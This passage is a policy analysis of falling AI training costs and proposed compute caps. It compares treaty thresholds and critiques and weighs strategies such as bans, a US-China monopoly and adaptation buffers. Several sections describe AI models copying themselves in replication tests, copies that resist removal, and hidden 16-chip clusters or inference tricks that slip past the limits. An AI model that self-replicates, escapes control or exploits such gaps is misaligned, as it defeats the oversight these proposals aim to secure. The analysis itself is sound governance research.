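Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, or about $77 million in chip rental at the earlier rate. At 10^22 FLOP, 16 H100s could train it in a week for $7,700. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the wait is

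years = log(10^26 / 10^22) / log r = 4 / log r

with logarithms to base 10.

| Fall per year | Source of the rate | Halving time | Years to reach 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, very small models | 18 months | 20 |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's older estimate, rounded | 7.6 months | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's current best guess | 3.6 months | 4.0 |
| 16-fold | Scher's median | 3 months | 3.3 |
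| 60-fold | Scher's weighted mean | 2 months | 2.2 |

Across Scher's 80% interval, from 2-fold to 200-fold, the time available to a government ranges from 13 years down to less than two. Barnett uses a narrower range, from 3-fold to 60-fold, but the time still varies by a factor of almost four.

These waits all assume a constant rate. A longer record suggests a slower fall. nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, cost $73 to train and matched GPT-2, which had cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes attributes roughly sixfold of that 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware, and the remaining 100-fold is about 1.9-fold a year. The rate could also rise if AI speeds up its own development, though METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithm optimisation.

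If new methods help large training runs most, the compute needed for a capability falls more slowly as that amount shrinks. In an invented example, a year's new methods cut the compute 10-fold for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP but only twofold for one that needs 10^22, with a steady change in between. The capability that starts at 10^26 FLOP needs 10^25 after one year and about 1.5 × 10^24 after two. It takes a little over six years to reach 10^22, compared with four if the cut stayed 10-fold every year.

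An open-weight release can make this calculation irrelevant because it removes the training cost altogether. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models in 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of test scores. Even if the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, it would fall only about fourfold in four months.

### Whether one rate fits all four thresholds

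Measured progress tends to be faster at harder thresholds. *The Price of Progress* found that, for graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that choosing a hard threshold instead of an easy one could change an earlier estimate about tenfold.

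The two costs can't keep falling at such different rates. If the hard score costs 1,000 times as much as the easy one, the gap closes in 2.4 years at those rates, and after that the hard score would cost less to reach. That would break the ordering rule, so either the faster fall slows down or the slower one speeds up. Very fast rates are therefore more believable for the first year or two after somebody reaches a new level than for a whole decade.

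Rates also vary by skill. Mertens and colleagues found shared progress of 7.5-fold on general knowledge and 11-fold on mathematics over the same period.

Tests of coding and mathematics are at least relevant to the automation of AI research, but there is little evidence on how fast the cost of reaching a given score falls. *The Price of Progress* had only 21 price points for its software engineering test, too few to rule out no fall at all. Coding skill also differs from the ability to choose good experiments, and acceleration thresholds depend on the organisation using the model, so there is no fixed score to track.

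Helping weapons developers depends more on knowledge, which seems harder to fit into a small model. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models distilled from it. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on a mathematics test, not far below R1's 97.3%. On graduate-level science questions, where guessing would score 25%, it scored 33.8% and R1 scored 71.5%. The cost of a model that gives competent scientific advice may therefore fall more slowly than the cost of one that is competent at mathematics.

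None of these tests measures how much a model helps a person in a laboratory, which is the ability that matters here. The large trial by Hong and colleagues does, but only for mid-2025 models, so it can't show how fast the cost is falling. Researchers could repeat the trial each year with the cheapest models that seem good enough, though this would be slow and expensive.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did better than its predecessor in Palisade's autonomous replication tests, which is some sign of progress. But comparing the success rates of two similar models doesn't show how quickly the compute needed for a fixed success rate falls. Adding Pan and colleagues' earlier results wouldn't give a rate either, because their test was easier.

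Survival on a hostile network is also a moving threshold, and tests on fixed, weakly defended servers can't measure how quickly the defences improve.

No one has measured how fast the compute needed for broadly superhuman AI falls, because no system has reached that threshold. If the scaling-law estimate of 10^35 FLOP fell 16-fold each year, it would reach 10^26 in seven and a half years. But the 16-fold rate comes from abilities that models already had, where developers had working examples to imitate and sometimes a stronger model to copy from, and neither exists for superhuman AI. The compute needed might fall slowly until the first success and very quickly afterwards.

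### Why the trend does not reveal the ultimate minimum

If the compute needed for a capability falls from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP, the data up to that point would look the same whether the ultimate minimum is 10^21 or 10^12 FLOP.

A fast fall in cost doesn't show that the ultimate minimum is very low, because some savings run out. Byrnes notes that a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and that developers can't store a number in less than one bit. If early training runs were wasteful, the cost can also fall steeply until developers have removed the waste, and then stop falling steeply.

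When the cost levels off, it isn't necessarily close to the ultimate minimum, either. In the earlier example of sorting 1,000 items, bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, can take 499,500 comparisons. A programmer who only tried to improve bubble sort would soon stop making progress and might conclude that sorting always takes many comparisons. Merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than 8,977. We know there is little left to gain only because of a proof that no comparison-based method can guarantee fewer than 8,530.

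Today's AI trends describe variations on one approach. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like method would need far less compute, its discovery could suddenly cut the current minimum cost by several orders of magnitude. A trend fitted to language models would not predict that drop.

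## The thresholds behind proposed compute caps

A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on training compute, or on the size of chip clusters that nobody monitors. Anyone who proposes one has to pick a number, and the number implies a belief about which ability is dangerous and how little compute could produce it. In the earlier notation, a ban on training above L FLOP prevents capability T only if

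L < C(T)

because otherwise someone can reach T without breaking the rule.

### Bans and limits that trigger scrutiny

Some caps forbid training above the limit, while others only require developers to report, test or secure their models. Laws of the second kind have started at higher thresholds than many of the proposed bans. The European Union's AI Act adds duties from 10^25 FLOP and a former US reporting rule started at 10^26, while several draft treaties would ban training above 10^24. One would expect scrutiny to start well below a ban, because a ban set too low forbids harmless models, whereas scrutiny only adds work and expense for their developers.

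*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals and gives 10^21 FLOP as the figure for the one by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. Under the treaty's text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), developers above 10^21 FLOP have to follow safety regulations, and the ban starts only at 10^24 FLOP. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a policy paper first published in 2023, also sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP but exempts an international research consortium.

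Two other proposals, from the campaign group PauseAI (2024) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), start at 10^25. The usual argument for 10^26 is administrative. Belfield (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025) notes that only a few companies can afford training runs that large, so most of the industry escapes the burden. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, calls thresholds of this kind "often imperfect but necessary".

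| Proposal | Limit in FLOP | Effect above the limit | Intended danger | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty (2023) | 10^21 and 10^24 | Regulation, then a ban | Human-level AI and beyond | Compute is a proxy for capability |
| Bilge's treaty (2023) | 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^25 | Joint international laboratory only, then a ban | Unsafe advanced AI | A joint laboratory could develop it safely |
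| Trager and colleagues (2023) | 10^24 | Regulation | Risky civilian AI | More compute usually brings more capability |
| *Taking control* (2023, revised 2025) | 10^24 | Ban outside the consortium | Human extinction | AI already near human level on some measures |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10^22 and 10^24 | Monitoring, then a ban | Superintelligence | Nobody knows where danger begins |
| PauseAI (2024) | 10^25 | Ban unless safety is guaranteed | AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Nobody knows how to build it safely |
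| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10^25 | Pause in training | Uncontrollable AI | Compute is measurable and already used in law |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Testing, security and incident reports | Systemic risk | Presumed "high impact capabilities" |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 | Reports to the government | Large-scale harm from future models | Few developers affected |
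| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) and SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Safety duties, or published plans and incident reports | Catastrophic harm | Imperfect but usable measure |

The figures for Bilge and for Trager and colleagues come from Scholefield and colleagues. Some proposed bans would start higher than any of these. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists a 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre that would regulate training from 10^25 FLOP and ban it from 10^27.

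### Where the numbers come from

*Taking control* gives one of the more explicit arguments for a number. It cites Hans Moravec's 1998 prediction that computers would match the brain's processing power around the 2020s, GPT-4's score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and experts who expected human-level AI within a few years.

These facts suggest that danger may be near, but they don't imply a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Moravec's prediction was about a computer's speed, and converting speed to total training compute requires assuming how long the system learns. Thirty years at Carlsmith's central estimate gives 10^24, but Miotti doesn't make that calculation. The exam score came from GPT-4, which was trained with an estimated 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP (*Data-Centric AI Governance*, 2024), about 22 times the proposed limit.

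PauseAI used GPT-4 as its reference point. It proposes stopping the training of more powerful models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, those with more than a trillion parameters, or those expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. By the same estimate, GPT-4 itself exceeds the compute limit.

Many of the numbers seem to have been set relative to the best models of the time. In early 2025, Raman and colleagues treated 10^25 FLOP as the frontier, 10^26 as above it and 10^24 as below it. The earlier extrapolation puts the largest training runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by late 2026, so all three figures are now below the frontier.

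People also disagree about whether the limits should rise or fall. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. Belfield expects the 10^26 limit to rise to keep the number of regulated models small. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports a similar recommendation to raise the EU's limit to 10^26. Miotti's treaty provides for a yearly review of its limits, which are expected to fall because better methods will let developers build dangerous systems with less compute.

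Both positions make sense for their own purpose. A limit based on danger has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to spare small developers has to rise as chips get cheaper. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest running a broad set of tests and lowering the danger-based limit when a new model matches an older one's results with less compute. They would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

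### The draft agreement's four numbers

Scher and colleagues propose the most detailed limits, in a draft published by MIRI in November 2025. They limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, though they would rather restrict the abilities themselves. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. As of August 2025, developers had used slightly more than that for models near the state of the art, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues expect models below it to be safe with the methods of the time, but they want a buffer because those methods will have improved by the time any agreement starts. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the major powers scrap dozens of existing warships.

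To train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only training methods from an approved list. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have seemed harmless so far, and using that much compute takes about a week on 16 H100s, which nobody is likely to do by accident. By monitoring this range, inspectors would also learn how much capability developers can get from a given amount of compute, which would help them decide whether to lower the limits.

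A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training, including any training of models that existed before the agreement. Governments can't recall open-weight models, so the draft lets people keep using them and tries to prevent large modifications. The limit still allows ordinary fine-tuning, since 1% of DeepSeek-R1's training compute is only 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the limit. This could matter because Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute.

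The limit would probably stop the most compute-intensive improvements. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, mainly on reasoning. Scher and colleagues give rounded totals of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1, so the extra training probably took several times 10^23 FLOP.

The last number, for hardware, is 16 H100s. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than that has to be in a declared, monitored facility. A cluster of 16 would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues consider somewhat impractical. They chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are harder to find, though they say the limit might have to drop to eight.

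The hardware limit makes the 10^24 FLOP ban much harder to break than the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training. Sixteen H100s perform 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so someone with an unmonitored cluster could exceed the further-training limit in under three months, if the model is small enough to train in the cluster's memory.

Inspectors would also struggle to find clusters slightly above the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, about 600 times the size of the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored. Sales records help, but the owners of hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips remain unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as limits get lower.

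### Testing the draft against each threshold

The 10^24 FLOP ban is best suited to broadly superhuman AI, the main danger the draft addresses. Late-2026 models still aren't broadly superhuman despite using far more training compute, so the ban leaves a wide safety margin for methods like today's, but a much smaller one for a new approach. At the low end of the lifetime estimates, a brain-like system would need only 10^23 FLOP to reach human level. Inspectors would reject a declared run because its methods weren't on the approved list, but an undeclared run could finish on an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips. The draft guards against such a run mainly by restricting research.

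Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop before AI can automate AI research. Once such a system exists, it could find methods that make up for the limits on hardware, so governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Their draft focuses on training because they hoped no such system existed yet.

That assumption looks weaker now that METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. If the models behind that acceleration count as substantially automating research, a ban on new training comes too late, and the draft needs the more invasive controls its authors hoped to avoid.

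The limit on clusters would slow a small automated project without preventing it. Running the 87 copies from the earlier example fills a cluster of 16 H100s. The owner can't reserve half the chips for experiments, because the other eight would have only 640 gigabytes of memory and the model takes up 671. The cluster would have to alternate between running the copies and testing their ideas. With half the year for each, it could complete about 250 tests of 10^21 FLOP, each below the level that requires approval. The project would violate the restrictions on research but none of the four compute limits.

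The ban would stop some future models that could help weapons developers, but it would leave today's open-weight models in use, and 16 unmonitored chips are enough to run a large one. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to reduce misuse as well as the risk from superintelligence. It would do so mainly by preventing the development of more capable models.

The limits fit specialised biological models poorly. Evo, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, would need approval, and the largest version of Evo 2, at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal without an exemption. The draft allows exemptions for activities such as medical technology. Whoever grants them would have to judge what a biological model can do, which is hard to infer from its training compute.

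The ban would not prevent autonomous replication, at least if that means making one working copy. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B copied itself in Palisade's tests, and by the earlier estimate, training it took about two-thirds of the compute the ban would allow. A lasting population of copies may require a more capable model, but nobody knows whether training one would take more than 10^24 FLOP.

A cap of 10^25 would be weaker still. It would permit new training runs on the scale of R1 and of all four Qwen models that copied themselves. PauseAI's rule on models expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities could cover some of these, but only if someone correctly predicts their abilities before training. Miotti's lower limit of 10^21 would cover every model discussed here, including Evo. It would also cover any run that uses 16 H100s for more than about 18 hours, so regulators would have to deal with many harmless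 models.

### The case against training limits

In the best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that such thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. None of the policies that adopted 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP included a reason for choosing that number. When Hooker wrote, no deployed model had reached the US limit, although models far below it already produced toxic text and leaked private data.

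Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. For example, Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. The difference in compute is smaller, because Meta trained Llama-3 8B on far more text. Training it on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the 3.8 × 10^24 that *Data-Centric AI Governance* gives for Falcon. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would still forbid Falcon 180B while permitting Llama-3 8B, the better model.

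Hooker also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Scher and colleagues agree that researchers can't predict this well, but see it as a reason to set the limit low. The disagreement is about whether it is worse to allow a dangerous model or to ban harmless ones. A ban on many harmless models is acceptable to someone who thinks a single error could kill everyone, but not to someone who worries mostly about present harms.

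Hooker also complains that policies don't define FLOP carefully enough, which leaves loopholes. Miotti's treaty, for example, defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, so a run that used only 16-bit numbers would, read literally, count as zero. The MIRI draft closes this gap by counting either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentage could work for deciding which models to examine, but it would be a strange basis for a ban because it would forbid the same share of models however many were dangerous.

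*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU and US thresholds don't cover inference. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a model that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, but 10^24 is the MIRI draft's limit, so a training run at that limit could be enough. At the earlier rates, the smaller training run would save about $76 million, enough to rent an H100 for 28 million hours. Someone who needs answers to only a few hard questions could therefore spend far less overall, even after paying for the extra inference.

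Limits on clusters help because a hidden project with sixteen H100s would have only about 140,000 chip-hours a year, too few to replace much training with inference. Monitored data centres could replace more, because the draft lets them keep running permitted models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the growing use of inference could undermine their plan if governments wait too long.

### Compute as a first filter

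Heim and Koessler reply that critics expect too much of a compute threshold. They argue that it should only identify models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine which safeguards they need. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders, such as cloud providers, can check it. Compute also rises with development cost, so a threshold mostly exempts small developers. Better measures of risk exist, but they are harder to apply and most require a finished model.

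Using a threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. If a regulator examines Falcon 180B and finds nothing alarming, it has only lost some time. The answer is weaker for dangerous models that used little compute, because the filter doesn't flag them for review. Heim and Koessler accept that such models could exist and would leave some of them, such as specialised ones, to other rules. The filter also depends on honest reporting. According to Ansari, neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical check on the compute figures that developers report.

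The reply is an even weaker defense of a ban. When a limit triggers scrutiny, tests can clear a harmless model, but under a ban nobody trains the model, so there is nothing to test. Supporters of a ban need a separate argument that waiting for the tests is too dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that a developer might not discover that a model is catastrophic until after creating it.

They address the problem of cheaper training by restricting research too, partly through the approved list of training methods. They also rely on whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the necessary skills. PauseAI likewise suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms.

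Research is harder to monitor than large data centres because an idea takes up no space and uses no electricity until somebody tests it. The approved list also applies only to training. Better prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so it falls outside the draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models. But Miotti's treaty lists new prompting techniques among the reasons dangerous AI will need less compute over time.

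## How the choice of threshold changes strategy

A compute cap can stop people from creating a dangerous system, but it does little about one that already exists. Models that can copy themselves are free to download, and models that help with biology as much as the best ones did in mid-2025 probably are too. Anthropic's models are improving at nearly twice their old pace, but nobody has built a broadly superhuman system. Whether a government can still prevent the danger therefore depends on which threshold it chooses.

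### How governments lose the option of restraint

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to reverse. Four are reversible, including AI companies' political influence and other states' refusal to admit inspectors. Six are difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips that nobody tracks. The other five are almost impossible to reverse:

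- continued algorithmic progress
- new approaches that need far less training compute or get much more out of inference
- the training of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of a model that can keep running without people.

Training a dangerous model is on this list even if the developer keeps it secret, because nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone. During training, developers spread many copies of a large model across many chips and save snapshots along the way. Even if a developer obeys a government order to delete everything, a rival government can't rule out a copy on a drive somewhere. Tamper-proof logs of the training run would still leave doubt, because someone might recover the parameters by measuring the hardware's physical signals, which the developer could do much more easily than a thief.

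Governments would then have to control who runs the model. Barnett describes how inspectors could look for forbidden uses, such as weapons development or AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Both methods have to cover every cluster that can hold the dangerous model. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored can hold a one-terabyte model, so the hardware limit would have to fall to cover smaller clusters, which inspectors are least likely to find. As a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm that the chips have no power.

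Policing how people use AI also makes restraint less popular. Barnett's plan lets everyone keep using existing models, which keeps its economic cost fairly low. Once a dangerous model exists, that freedom has to be limited, possibly when people depend on AI far more than they do now.

### What follows from each threshold

If a model that can make one working copy of itself is already too dangerous, limits on training have failed. Governments would have to police every computer with even one suitable chip, and none of the treaty proposals attempts that. Safety would depend almost entirely on better-protected servers, faster detection of intruders and identity checks at cloud providers, which no model in RepliBench passed.

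Nobody has yet demonstrated a population of model copies that survives attempts to remove it, so it is still worth preventing the release of a model that could produce one. Removing one could be extraordinarily hard. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. Even these might fail, since some data centres have shielding.

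Limits on training can prevent the automation of AI research only until someone trains the first model capable of it. That model can then find better training methods just by running, which lowers the compute everyone else needs to train one. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* quotes Google DeepMind's description of the danger as "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

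Automated research also undermines controls on human researchers. Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. But interviews with human researchers would reveal little about a model working on 16 hidden chips, so governments would have to start policing use as soon as such a model existed. How long restraint could last after that depends on how many chips useful experiments need, which is disputed. If small tests are enough, restraint might last only months. If experiments need thousands of chips, limits on clusters would still slow a project that had stolen the model.

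For weapons development, limits on training can prevent better AI advisers but can't withdraw the ones people have already downloaded. A company can refuse dangerous requests to its own service, but not to a private copy. Restraint therefore helps only until free models catch up, which takes roughly four to ten months according to Epoch AI and *How far behind are open models*. Epoch AI also estimated in August 2025 that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it added that the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models for particular tests. Because the delay is so short, strategy has to rely mainly on defence.

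Limits on training work best against broadly superhuman AI because nobody has built it. Suppose a ban covers training runs that use more than a thousandth of the compute such a system needs. By the earlier formula, the ban works for three years if the compute needed falls 10-fold a year (r = 10), and for a little over six years if it falls 3-fold (r = 3). If restrictions on research cut r to 1.5, the ban works for 17 years. Controls on research can therefore add more time than a much lower cap would. However, the discovery of a brain-like method could make the ban useless immediately.

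A government that prevents superhuman AI doesn't have to police the use of weaker models for this purpose. If prevention fails, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres if the system reaches superhuman ability through a million copies working together, but they have to search almost everywhere if a single copy is that capable on a few chips.

The number of chips each system needs could also affect how a hostile system would treat people. Byrnes imagines a system with one server, a solar cell and a remotely operated robot, which it uses to build more robots from salvaged car parts. Such a system might not need human civilisation. If controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end chips, this plan would fail, and the system would have a reason to keep human industry running.

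### The lead of the largest developers

Even if dangerous abilities spread, the companies with the most compute may have stronger systems that can protect everyone else. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling costs. The "access effect" is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that everyone, including the largest investors, gets a better model for the same money.

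A simple version of their model shows how long the leaders' advantage lasts. Suppose that all developers benefit equally from better methods and that a follower has 1/R as much training compute as the leader. The follower then reaches each capability

log R / log r years

after the leader does.

| Follower's training compute | Delay if r = 3 | Delay if r = 10 | Delay if r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
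| A tenth of the leader's | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| A thousandth | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| A hundred-thousandth | 10.5 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |

Faster progress shortens the delay, which gives everyone else less time to prepare for the weaker model. But the leader always has R times as much compute, so it can still keep the stronger one.

Leaders can also extend the delay by spending more. If r is 10 and the leader's training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the recent rate for the largest runs, while the follower's stays constant, the delay grows by about half a year every year. If the leader releases a model's parameters or they leak, it loses this advantage for that model. Choussat recalls that in 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within a week anyone could download it.

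### Whether that lead can protect everyone

The hope that stronger systems will contain weaker ones rests on four premises:

1. The largest investors reach dangerous abilities first.
2. They stay well ahead as those abilities spread.
3. A stronger system can prevent the harm that a weaker one makes possible.
4. The people who control the stronger system use it for that purpose in time.

Pilz and colleagues argue for the first two and treat the others as uncertain. Byrnes had criticised this hope earlier in 2023. He argued that causing a pandemic takes a fixed level of ability, however capable other people's systems are, and that powerful organisations might not use their advantage to protect anyone.

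General models mostly support the premise that large investors reach new capabilities first. GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, had mathematics and coding abilities not seen in earlier models. Specialised biology is an exception. Pilz and colleagues note that training the protein-structure model AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3.

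The premise is less likely to hold for superhuman AI. Byrnes points out that researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on enormous ones. A start-up or university group could discover a much more efficient method and take it to human level with whatever chips it had. The largest companies would then have no warning period, although they could probably copy the method and run it at a larger scale.

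Staying ahead also matters less for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues cite programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more now barely improves them. Advice about a known pathogen could have a similar ceiling. Once a model reliably gives correct answers, a better one can't add much, and the leader's advantage on that task disappears. There is no sign of such a ceiling for superhuman AI, but the leaders could still lose ground if they slowed down to make their systems safe and others didn't.

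The premise that strong systems can stop weaker ones is most convincing for hacking, because a company with a better model can find and fix flaws in its software before attackers have a comparable model. The premise is much less convincing for biology. Pilz and colleagues accept that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped to design.

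Byrnes's point about fixed ability is strongest here. If a person can make a dangerous virus today, a tenfold improvement in somebody else's AI doesn't take that ability away. The better AI has to contribute to a defense, such as a vaccine or an early warning system, which people then have to manufacture and distribute. Better AI may shorten the design work to days but shorten manufacturing and distribution much less.

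For superhuman AI, this premise depends on whether anyone can control the system. A superhuman system that reliably followed instructions might be the best defence anyone has ever had, particularly if its owner used it to stop others from building dangerous systems, but an uncontrollable one would be useless for defence. Pilz and colleagues add that even if the leading developers recognised the danger and refused to deploy such a system, falling costs would let a growing number of others build one.

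Byrnes's doubts about motives apply to every threshold. He compares the problem to gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more transmissible or deadly in order to study them. Many clever people and powerful institutions could work on banning the dangerous kind, but most aren't trying, and a few are making the problem worse. Organisations with much better AI could fail for the same reasons.

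Pilz and colleagues partly agree. They expect that governments may have to pay companies to build defences, and that some defences would need access to sensitive networks or private messages. The record since 2023 is mixed. The restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, but the US government missed its deadline for updating the rules on DNA screening, a defence that doesn't depend on better AI.

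*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* doubts more generally that innovation alone can give defenders the advantage. It accepts that cheaper and better defences help somewhat, but expects this approach to work for fewer technologies than enthusiasts suggest.

On this evidence, Pilz and colleagues' hope is reasonable for hacking, but Byrnes has the better case on biological weapons. Their disagreement matters most for superhuman AI, where the outcome could depend on decisions by the one or two organisations that control the first such system.

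### A lasting ban or a shared monopoly

A lasting ban is the natural policy for someone who thinks nobody can yet control superhuman AI. It has to cover every country and include limits on research. Barnett thinks major powers are unlikely to accept the necessary inspections today, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. A ban is a poor response to AI that helps people build weapons, because it has to stay in force while the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls towards one.

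Choussat suggests that the United States and China could instead keep dangerous systems for themselves. Together they would monopolise the AI chip supply chain and deny superintelligence to everyone else. Both have a reason to cooperate, since neither wants terrorists to have weapons of mass destruction or other states to threaten its dominance. Choussat's precedent is US-Soviet cooperation to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

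This arrangement fits a threshold based on misuse by small groups. It does much less to prevent loss of control, because the two states most likely to build an uncontrollable system could keep trying. It also concentrates enormous power. To address this, Choussat proposes dividing control of a government project among many people, as with nuclear weapons, so that no small group could use the system to seize power.

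A shared monopoly on chips would also weaken as dangerous systems needed fewer of them. Choussat describes how this happened with encryption. The US government had a near-monopoly for over thirty years, partly because only institutions could afford the machines. Researchers published the RSA encryption method in the late 1970s, but ordinary computers weren't fast enough to run it until the early 1990s, after which the government's control collapsed.

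There is some interest in narrower cooperation. Brookings published essays by members of a US-Chinese dialogue on whether the two countries could work together against AI misuse by non-state actors, and whether an agreement between only two countries would be enough. Anthropic instead favours the United States and its allies securing a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which it argues would also help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. If r is 10, this lead is equivalent to 10 to 100 times as much compute. It might give them time to build defences, but only if they use the time for that instead of racing faster.

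### Using the delay to prepare

Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025) against trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced systems from policies aimed at a fixed ability. Controls on large clusters can keep up with the most advanced systems because those systems keep getting bigger. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is fixed, so more people can obtain it each year.

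Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, governments could watch the enrichment plants. Eventually, anyone with enough land would be a suspect, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become both more invasive and less effective.

Toner would use the period between a capability's first appearance and its spread as an "adaptation buffer". Governments could then help infrastructure operators improve their security, develop broad vaccines, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models or forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

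In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz similarly recommend preparing for the spread of dangerous abilities while delaying it in some cases, for example by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. So the disagreement with supporters of nonproliferation is smaller than it seems. Toner accepts a delay of a year or two, and many of Toner's opponents want little more than that.

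This strategy fails if nobody uses the buffer to adapt. Toner thought the world had already entered the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens. That was twenty months ago, and the estimates above put open models only 4 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so that buffer may already have ended. Toner warns that adaptation might fail if progress is very fast, and says the argument doesn't cover AI takeover. Although people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

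### Controlling physical inputs

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how controls on AI weaken even if nobody changes them. Each potential user compares the value of a capability with the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more people want the capability than the authorities are willing to allow, and enforcement can become too expensive to sustain. Sytsma recommends methods whose costs grow slowly with the number of people to monitor, and controls on the specific inputs that turn an AI capability into harm.

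Screening DNA orders at a limited number of suppliers, for example, costs roughly the same whether a hundred or a million people have a dangerous model, as long as the number of orders stays the same. Inspecting a million people's computers, however, costs far more than inspecting a hundred people's. DNA screening also works against people who don't use AI.

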